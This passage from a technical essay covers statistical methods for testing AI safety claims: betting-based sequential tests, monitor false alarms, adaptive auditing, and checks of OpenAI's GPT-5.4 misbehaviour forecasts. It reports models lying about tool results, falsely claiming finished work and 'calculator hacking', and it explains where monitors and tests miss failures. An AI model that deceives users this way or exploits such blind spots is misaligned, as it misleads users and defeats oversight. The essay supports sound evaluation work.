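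If there were no failures, Wald's test would accept the claim after about 7,800 trials. This is far fewer than the 29,956 trials without a failure needed to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10,000, but it establishes less. The test has only chosen a rate of 1 in 10,000 over 3 in 10,000, and the true rate could easily be 1.5 in 10,000.

Early stopping saves trials, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found for claims that a capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026), which tests AI agents for deterioration between versions, reports that Wald's test needed 22 trials on average, compared with 100 for a fixed design. Savings that large require failures common enough to appear in a few dozen trials.

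The drawback of Wald's test is that the evaluator has to follow its stopping rule. In practice, an evaluator may stop early when money runs out, or resume testing after getting more money or hearing of an incident.

### Testing by betting

Ramdas and colleagues describe a newer approach that lets the evaluator stop or continue for any reason. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim. Before each trial, the evaluator chooses a bet whose payoff is never negative and, if the claim is true, is on average no more than the amount bet, then puts the whole payoff into the next bet. If the claim is true, no strategy makes money reliably, so a large fortune is evidence that the claim is false.

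The evaluator's wealth is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. The sequence of wealth values over time is an e-process, and this bound holds no matter when the evaluator decides to stop.

The error guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the claim is true

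For a 5% error rate, the evaluator rejects the claim when wealth reaches 20. A bettor who starts with 1 and plays a game that gives them no advantage has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts. If many such bettors each stopped on reaching 20, and more than 5% of them got there, their average final wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a game that gives them no advantage.

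#### Six failures, one bet

In the running example, the evaluator can bet that the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Each trial multiplies the evaluator's wealth by the probability of its result at the bet rate, divided by its probability at the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. A failure multiplies wealth by 3, and a clean trial multiplies it by 0.9997/0.9999, or about 0.9998. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, wealth stays the same on average. At any lower rate it shrinks on average, so the bet tests the whole claim of "at most 1 in 10,000".

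Suppose the failures come at equal intervals, with the sixth on trial 20,000. The evaluator's wealth is then

3⁶ × 0.9998^19,994 ≈ 13

The wealth is again the likelihood ratio. It is below 20, so this test does not reject the claim, although the single binomial test did. The evaluator accepts a small delay in exchange for being able to look at the results at any time. An immediate seventh failure would raise the wealth to 40, and the test would then reject the claim.

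The timing of the failures now matters as well as their number. The evaluator rejects the claim the first time wealth reaches 20, and each failure has a deadline for causing this:

| Failure | Rejects the claim if it comes by about trial |
|---|---|
| Third | 1,500 |
| Fourth | 7,000 |
| Fifth | 12,500 |
| Sixth | 18,000 |
| Seventh | 23,500 |

If the sixth failure had come on trial 17,000, the evaluator would have rejected the claim immediately. The rejection would stand even if the next 3,000 trials had no failures and wealth fell back to 13.

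#### How much the freedom costs

A threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary to keep the chance of a false rejection at or below 5%. In this example, a system that averages exactly one failure per 10,000 trials has about a 3.5% chance of ever being falsely rejected, and about a 1.8% chance within 20,000 trials. Part of the gap below 5% exists because each failure triples the evaluator's wealth, so the failure that crosses the threshold usually carries the wealth well past 20. The rest exists because Ville's inequality also covers trials that the evaluator will never run.

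*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to recover some of this loss. If the evaluator commits to a maximum number of trials, a lower threshold can give the same protection, and the evaluator can still stop early. With a maximum of 20,000 trials, a threshold of 13 would have about a 3% chance of a false rejection, and the six failures would be just enough to reject the claim. However, the evaluator must choose the threshold before the first trial and cannot continue past the maximum.

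The choice of bet also affects the test's power. A bet on a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 gains in the long run only if the true rate is above about 1.8 in 10,000. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 26,000 trials on average to reject the claim. If it is 1.5 in 10,000, the claim is false, but the evaluator will probably never reject it, because the losses on clean trials outweigh the gains on failures.

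An evaluator who is unsure which rate to bet on can split the stake. If half goes on 3 in 10,000 and half on 10 in 10,000, wealth after the six failures would be about 6.7, because the half bet on the higher rate would have lost nearly everything. Ramdas and colleagues also describe estimating the rate from earlier trials and betting on the latest estimate. Both methods keep the 5% guarantee because the evaluator places every bet before seeing its result.

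### What the guarantee assumes

The betting test assumes that, if the claim is true, each trial has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier trials. The trials don't have to be independent, and the failure rate may drift over time, provided it never goes above that limit.

Repeated prompts violate this condition because failures cluster on the same prompts. Three failures in a row on one bad prompt multiply wealth by 27, and the evaluator may reject a true claim. One remedy is to bet once per prompt instead of once per trial, so that repeated failures on one prompt count only once. With 100 trials per prompt, the limit becomes 1% per prompt, as in the earlier count of failing prompts, so the evaluator can bet on a rate of 3%. If 6 of 200 prompts produce failures, wealth ends at about 14, nearly the same as before.

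Choosing prompts in response to earlier results can violate the condition too. A claim about average traffic doesn't limit the failure rate on the hardest prompts, so an evaluator who looks for those prompts can accumulate large winnings by betting against a true claim. Sequential methods let evaluators check results early without raising the false-positive rate, but they don't correct for a biased sample, a changed grader or the wrong population.

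### Monitors that never stopped firing

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, showed how badly this can go in practice. They studied AI models that forecast quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. A small "adapter" corrected each model's forecasts as the true values came in, and a betting monitor checked for changes in the adapter's errors. The monitor compared each new error with the previous 250 and bet that the new ones would be unusually large. It raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, then started again from 1.

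The monitor's guarantee assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. When Han and Qu ran it on artificial data with this property, it fired in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams that had not been deliberately corrupted, it fired in all 135 runs, and more than a thousand times in some of them. If the errors had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of runs with an alarm to about 7.

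Real data streams can drift, so some of these alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, traced one cause of false alarms to overlapping forecasts. The models forecast 96 steps ahead at every step, so consecutive forecasts were scored against sets of true values that shared 95 of their 96 entries. A single odd value could therefore raise dozens of scores in a row, and the monitor treated each score as separate evidence. In a controlled simulation, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. On the real streams, using only every 96th score cut the share of alarms from around 65% to around 4%. Grading a chatbot after every turn of a long conversation creates a similar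 overlap, because each grade depends on much of the same text.

The alarms did damage because each one triggered an automatic response. On the weather stream, this response made the adapter's errors grow uncontrollably with two of the three forecasting models, in all six runs on clean data. The adapter had never failed that way without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor on data where the guarantee is known to hold, over the full length of the planned deployment, and evaluating its automatic response separately.

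An adaptive system can also hide a real change. Han and colleagues found that the adapter adjusted to a lasting shift within 96 steps. Its errors then looked normal, while those of the original, uncorrected model stayed high. Someone monitoring an AI system that keeps learning would therefore be wise to also score a frozen copy.

### Auditors who choose the next test as they go

Red-teamers aim each attempt at whatever looked weak in the last one, instead of drawing prompts at random. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) makes this legitimate by testing the claim that the system performs adequately on *every* sizeable group of inputs, rather than on average. In the paper's experiments, a sizeable group contains at least 5% of all inputs. Because the claim covers every such group, an auditor may pick any of them for any reason,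 but must still draw cases at random from within it.

The auditor bets that the group's success rate is below the required level and collects winnings as errors appear. Zhou and colleagues also run a second bet, against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a weak group within a set budget of cases. Rejecting that hypothesis means the system has passed this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out, since an auditor who has found no weak group so far might still find one on the next attempt.

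One trial of the method used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human reviewers had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The required level was 83%, so the system passed on average but failed in that category. An automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories without being told what they were. With its most powerful version of the betting test, the auditor usually needed the fewest cases to reject the claim.

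Some audits in the paper's simulations reached a conclusion after only 15 to 25 cases because the failures are common. In a category with 58% accuracy, an auditor who bet on exactly that figure would need about 20 cases on average to reject a claim of 83% accuracy. The same calculation gave 26,000 trials for a failure rate of 3 in 10,000.

A pass depends heavily on the auditor. In simulations where the system had a real weakness, auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed it, and the resulting pass was correct only for the audit they had run. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies general robustness only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the auditor is certain to find a weak group eventually when one exists. Few red teams could show that they meet the second condition. Even then, a pass would provide no evidence about a problem confined to 1% of inputs.

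### Has the behaviour changed, or is the claim false?

Several tests for language models detect whether a system behaves differently from an earlier version. This is easier to test than a safety claim in one respect, because the evaluator can compare two sets of outputs without knowing the acceptable failure rate. But these tests can't replace a test of the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its system fails at most 1 time in 10,000. If the failure rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in 10,000, the system fails four times as often but still meets the limit. If the rate has instead been 3 in 10,000 since release, the claim was false from the start even though the system hasn't changed.

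Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to detect changes. The evaluator gives the same prompts to a reference model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each output from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches to tell the two sets of scores apart. For each new prompt, wealth is multiplied by

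[1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)] / e^ε

where *b* and *b*′ are the scores of the reference and current models, φ is the network's output and ε is the amount of change the evaluator will tolerate. If the models behave alike, the two φ terms cancel on average and wealth doesn't grow. Dividing by e^ε charges the bettor for the tolerance, so only a change larger than ε can be profitable in the long run.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared each model with itself. They also fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3 on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and translation, which made the model somewhat more toxic, and with a low tolerance the test detected all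 five.

In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a model that translates much better. The test correctly detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples. But the change was an improvement, so an alarm from this test is a reason to investigate, not yet a reason to withdraw anything. They add that the test isn't designed to catch backdoors (behaviours that appear only on a rare trigger), and that it needs a scoring program, which may not exist for behaviours such as deception.

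In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test whether changing a prompt or swapping the model shifts the meaning of the answers. They sample several answers before and after the change and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. They then shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. GPT-4's answers to a health question didn't shift significantly when they told it to answer as a doctor or in one of three other medical roles, but they did when it answered as a comedian or as a reviewer for an AI conference.

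This is a fixed-sample test, so an evaluator who repeats it every week gets the false alarms described above. It can also miss many real differences. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues changed details of a patient's record, some of which should have altered the medical advice and some of which shouldn't. With false positives limited to 5%, the test detected at most 23% of the changes that should have mattered for each of eight models. The result doesn't show whether the models ignored the details or the test was too weak to detect their response.

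Pass-or-fail counts can miss changes in an agent's behaviour. In one comparison in *AgentAssay*, tests of the pass rate had no power to detect such a change, but a test that used several measurements from each run did detect it. That change doesn't contradict a safety claim about the pass rate, but it may be a good reason to doubt that old evaluations still apply.

Some monitors are designed to detect only harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore shifts that don't make performance substantially worse, and provides sequential tests that do this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's average error since deployment with its error under the original conditions. To test a safety claim, however, the evaluator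 has to compare the failure rate with the limit the developer stated, because the developer may have underestimated the original error.

The two kinds of test work well together when a developer updates a system. Suppose an evaluator has bet against the claim through 30,000 clean trials, which have reduced the evaluator's wealth to about 0.0025. If an update then makes the system much worse, the evaluator needs nine failures in quick succession to reach 20, because the old version's good record counts in the new version's favour. An evaluator who had kept half the original stake in reserve, and bet it when a shift test detected the update, would need only four.

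## What happened when safety predictions were checked against later data?

Developers rarely publish a numerical forecast of their system's failures and then publish what happened. The fullest example is OpenAI's deployment simulation study, in which Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT and later counted the failures. Most forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. But on average they were no more accurate than assuming no change, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21.

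### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The team took real ChatGPT conversations between users and an earlier model, GPT-5.2. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An older model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. The forecast for each of the 20 categories was the smoothed share of replies that failed.

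Eleven categories cover content OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, hate and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working on something in the background.

After release, the team ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, using about 200,000 conversations from each earlier model.

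Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes from 21 April. The paper describes 6 March as before the release, but the model was apparently released on 5 March. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), has that date, and the measurement window, which was meant to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March. The one-day difference hardly matters, because nobody had counted any failures yet. The April update matters more. The researchers made those forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but GPT-5.4 had been in use for over six weeks, so OpenAI could not have relied on them when it decided to release the model.

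### Did simulation beat simpler forecasts?

The first two registered hypotheses compared the simulation with forecasting methods that require fewer resources, and a third concerned new kinds of failure. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a "no change" forecast, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

The second hypothesis was that it would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's challenging prompts, the adversarial set that made earlier models misbehave. The team made these forecasts by fitting a line for each category that related a model's failure rate on the prompts to its failure rate in real traffic, both on a logarithmic scale, using data from only three earlier models. They could do this for nine of the 20 categories.

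The likelihood score for a forecast rate *p*, given *K* failures in *N* real replies, was

loss = −[*K* · log *p* + (*N* − *K*) · log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower loss is better. For each category, the team subtracted the simpler forecast's loss from the simulation's loss, and then averaged the differences.

They tested this average by flipping the signs of the category differences. If neither method is better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the real data do. In the final comparison with challenging prompts, 24 of the 512 did, so p = 0.047.

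The p-values moved a great deal between versions of the analysis:

| Version | Simulation against no change | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Two mistakes explain the last row, and the team found both after seeing the outcomes. Someone had typed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, so the typing error made a forecast of "no change" look much less accurate than it was. Correcting that number accounts for nearly all of the increase from 0.20 to 0.66. Fixing the other mistake, which was in the code for the challenging-prompt forecasts, made those forecasts more accurate.

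Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, which makes them more credible. But the team already knew the outcome when it made them, and Williams and colleagues say that their p-value of 0.047 should not be called confirmatory. That p-value also came from the secondary hypothesis, and a Bonferroni correction for two tests would have required a value below 0.025.

#### What preregistration did and didn't do

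Preregistration made all of this visible. Without dated versions, a less scrupulous team could have published the 0.006 and omitted the rest. But preregistration did not prevent the mistakes, because registering a number does not correct it. A developer could reduce this risk by doing a full rehearsal on an earlier release, then registering the code and input data as well. A rehearsal using GPT-5.2's rates taken directly from the data would probably have exposed the typing error.

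The March row seems the most relevant to someone deciding at release whether to trust such forecasts, because only the March forecasts existed by then. Neither p-value in that row is below 0.05.

Common failures also dominate the average error, so a method could score best on this test while forecasting the rarest and perhaps most serious failures badly. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and the fabrication category moved the average about 70 times as much, although the simulation's forecast for extremism was further off in proportion. Measuring errors as multiples would avoid this imbalance, but Williams and colleagues say that such errors are hard to test statistically.

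### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across its forecasts for the different models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median of about 1.5 as well, but they give almost the same median for the no-change forecast. The simulation was within a factor of two in 15 of 20 categories, and no change was within a factor of two in 13. Six of the categories show how varied the results were:

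| Failures per 100,000 replies | Simulation forecast | No-change forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation was clearly better at spotting some large changes, such as the tripling of lies about tools. Its worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Underestimates are worse than overestimates in a safety forecast, because a developer may release a model based on a rate that is too low.

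Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored perfectly on the prompts, which therefore predicted no change.

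Williams and colleagues attribute the 12 of 13 figure to the GPT-5.4 study in a forum post, but only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4. The rest came from the retrospective forecasts. More importantly, the figure covers only rates that changed by 1.5 times, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation got the direction right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. A developer should expect accuracy closer to 20 in 27, though mistaking the direction of a tiny change does little harm.

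### Unrealistic simulation or changed usage?

A replayed conversation can mislead in two ways. The simulation may not reproduce how the model runs in the real product, or people may use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had really held with GPT-5.4. The total error, written as a ratio, then splits into two factors:

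forecast / observed rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / observed rate)

The first factor shows the effect of changed usage, because the model and the simulation stay the same. The second shows the effect of an unrealistic simulation, because the conversations come from the same deployment. These effects can offset each other. If changed usage doubled a forecast and a faulty simulation halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

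For GPT-5.4, the unrealistic simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software used to run the model in the simulation and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tool use is harder to simulate because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay.

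To test whether simulating tools more realistically would help, the team simulated about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model imitated the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. It could hardly tell them apart, picking the simulated session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked the extra information. Misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 in these simulations were also close to its real ones. These results are good evidence that the simulation had become realistic, but little evidence about how well it predicts behaviour when usage changes. The paper also gives forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but doesn't report outcomes to compare them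 with.

The finding that usage mattered less comes from successive versions of one chatbot, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that it may not hold when a new model can do much more than the last. When a model gains a new ability, people will probably start conversations that nobody had with the old model.

### A forecast can be useful and still be false

Both hypotheses were about whether one forecast is more accurate than another. The more accurate forecast can still be badly wrong, or both can be nearly right. Checking whether a safety claim is true requires testing the claimed rate itself, and with samples this large, that test will reject almost any claimed rate.

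Harassment, for example, was forecast at 36.5 per 100,000 but observed at 63.4. The first step is to check how many replies the observed rate is based on. The paper drew on about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but it reports the observed rates for a "validation split" of unstated size. A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that OpenAI's production rates are based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model, so 200,000 is a cautious figure for the sample size.

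The forecast predicts 73 cases of harassment in 200,000 replies, and the observed rate corresponds to about 127. If the forecast were exactly right and the replies were independent, the chance of 127 or more cases would be about 7 in a billion.

This calculation treats the forecast as exact, but the forecast came from a simulation with its own sampling error. If the simulation also had 200,000 replies, the fair comparison is between 73 failures in one sample and 127 in another of the same size. If the true failure rates were equal, the chance of a split at least that uneven in this direction would be about 1 in 10,000, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

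Someone asking whether the simulation method is sound should allow for the small sample, but that explanation doesn't help someone relying on the published rate of 36.5.

A strict test would also reject much better forecasts, including ones that most people planning safeguards would still use. The team predicted 92.1 cases of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 replies and observed 110.2, about 20% more. With 200,000 replies, the binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.006 for that forecast.

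The system card's claim about harassment is easier to fault. The card gave a rate of 46.6 per 100,000, and OpenAI expected real rates to be lower than the card's figures because ChatGPT has safeguards beyond the model's own training. The 46.6 is therefore roughly an upper bound. The observed rate of 63.4 contradicts it with a p-value of about 0.0005, or about 0.01 after allowing for sampling error in a simulation of 200,000 replies.

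Observed rates were higher than the card's figures in 10 of its 11 categories of disallowed content. Some of the difference may come from changes in measurement, since the card and the paper also give different rates for GPT-5.2 in several categories. Their harassment rates for GPT-5.2 are nearly identical, at 55.9 and 56.0.

### Tolerance margins

The remedy is to state a tolerance margin in advance, which sets how far the true rate may exceed the forecast before the forecast counts as wrong. If a safety forecast of *f* has a margin of *M*, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that the true rate is at most *M* × *f*. Medical researchers do something similar when they test whether a new treatment is at most an agreed amount worse than an old one.

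With a margin, an evaluator can ask both whether the data contradict the claim and, with the burden of proof reversed, whether they demonstrate it. For harassment, with a 5% error rate and independent replies, the answers are:

| Margin | Highest rate allowed, per 100,000 | 63.4 observed in 200,000 replies | 63.4 observed in 700,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | Contradicts the claim | Contradicts the claim |
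| 1.5 times | 54.8 | Inconclusive (p = 0.055 against the claim) | Contradicts the claim (p = 0.001) |
| 2 times | 73.0 | Inconclusive (p = 0.06 for the claim) | Demonstrates the claim (p = 0.001) |

If the test allows a margin around the forecast, more data helps a developer whose forecast was roughly right, whereas without a margin it only makes rejection more certain. But the same observed rate can demonstrate a claim under one margin and contradict it under another, so whoever chooses the margin largely decides the result.

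A developer has an interest in a wide margin, and any margin chosen after the results is worthless. The developer knows best how inaccurate its own method tends to be, which is a reason to publish its past errors, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much error the public should accept. Even a 1.7-fold error, the gap between 36.5 and 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, amounts to about 269,000 extra cases per billion replies.

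The margin should also depend on the harm. A factor of two may be fine for needless requests for confirmation but far too generous for sexual content involving minors. For severe harms, a regulator or another body that answers to the people at risk seems best placed to set the margin. For other harms, a developer could reasonably set its own if it registers the margin before release and says what it will do if the rate exceeds it.

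OpenAI already applies a kind of tolerance. It says in its system card that it would have investigated further after "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories. If it had given a number instead of "substantial", an outsider could have checked that statement against the March data.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Replaying conversations can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing when a million are simulated. Two groups have tried to forecast rare failures from much smaller samples.

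*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses once still has some small probability *p* of getting a harmful answer the next time. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest *p*, and a small test set may contain none of them.

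The method extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the test set. Each prompt gets a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow an approximately straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* · ψₙ + *b*

Here ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to a much larger *n*.

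They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. An error of a factor of ten is large for an ordinary failure rate, but such a forecast may still help a developer who has seen no failures and would otherwise have only the rule of three.

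In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, such as a given recipe for chlorine gas. Calculating it takes little compute, but it doesn't cover the many other ways a model could word the same dangerous information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, remove that shortcut. They estimate the probability of *any* harmful answer to a prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, made by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. The copy produces harmful answers often, and each one then gets a weight to correct for this:

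estimated probability = average over samples of [*h* × (probability of the answer from the original model / its probability from the unsafe copy)]

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimate for the original model is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

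Testing a model with one answer per request can also miss most of the requests that it sometimes answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When it answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Small changes in wording also affected the probability of a harmful answer. One change raised a model's estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

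Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of a set of rephrased requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy, since randomly splitting 25 rephrasings per request puts versions of nearly every request in both groups. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems usually lack. The experiments covered small models answering single questions without extended reasoning.

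The two methods work well together, because Jones and colleagues' method uses a probability for each prompt and Angell and colleagues' method provides a better one. But neither group compared its forecasts with a real deployment. Both drew their "later" prompts from the same source as their test prompts, so their results don't account for changes in how people use the model. Real attackers adapt to the model, which is a reason to expect larger errors in practice.

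### Can outsiders do this with public conversations?

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, but they could replay public conversations instead. The best evidence so far that this works comes from OpenAI, whose staff have the private data to check it. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these through five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates in 19 categories with the rates in real traffic.

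Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking, a behavior new to that model, at about its real rate when tested on WildChat. Individual forecasts could still be far off. Sheahan and Carroll found that, across all five models, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

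Predictions based on WildChat conversations were least accurate for six categories of failure connected with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about what a tool returned. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short chats, so a model has few chances to fail in these ways.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because developers usually hide the model's private reasoning, which can show that the model had identified a statement as false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misleading or otherwise misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

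Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This suggests that public conversations can be used to rank models sensibly, though Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. It doesn't show that the predicted failure rates are right for the other companies' models, because checking them would require those companies' traffic data. An outsider can replay WildChat through any model with a public interface, but can't check the resulting forecast unless the developer publishes the rate it observed.

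## Why are unmodelled failure modes hard to test for?

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Graders using an older list would have had no category for it, and could have reported no problems even though GPT-5.4 did it about once in every 3,000 replies.

An unmodelled failure mode is a kind of failure that has no category or probability in the safety model. All the methods described so far can miss it. The failure count leaves it out, a significance test has power only against some alternatives, and Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero.

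### Why no test covers everything

Suppose a developer claims that its system fails in certain listed ways at most once in 10,000 trials, and the true rate is exactly that. The system also gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100 replies, but this failure isn't on the list. An evaluator who rejects the claim after 6 or more listed failures in 20,000 trials will do so 1.7% of the time, the same as if the medical advice were perfect, even though the sample contains about 200 dangerous replies. Running more trials doesn't help, because the test never has more than 5% power against this problem.

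Adding failure categories to the test helps only up to a point. If a test rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time, the results it accepts must have at least a 95% chance of occurring when the claim is true. A system whose failures produce only those results will always pass. Each added category also weakens the test for the others. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, power against a threefold violation in one of them was about 26%. With 1,000 categories, the evaluator would need 10 failures in that category to reject the claim, and power would fall to about 8%.

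Mayo (2000), in *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence*, discusses a physics experiment with the same weakness. Heinrich Hertz wanted to know whether cathode rays carry an electric charge. The needle of his electrometer stayed still, and he concluded that they don't. Fourteen years later, J. J. Thomson showed that gas left in the tube would have kept the needle still even if the rays were charged. When he removed enough of the gas, the deflection appeared. Hertz's result was therefore poor evidence that the rays had no charge. It is equally poor evidence of safety in a category missing from a grader's list that the grader reported no failures there.

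### Why updating can't add a hypothesis

A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however well it fits the data, because Bayes' theorem multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, which is known as Cromwell's rule. But nobody can assign a probability to a specific failure mode they haven't thought of. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, point out that standard Bayesian models in effect give such hypotheses zero, because the listed hypotheses already share all the probability.

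If a result has zero probability under every listed hypothesis, Bayes' theorem gives zero divided by zero, so the analyst at least notices a problem. A new failure mode is more dangerous when it produces data that are unlikely but possible under the listed hypotheses.

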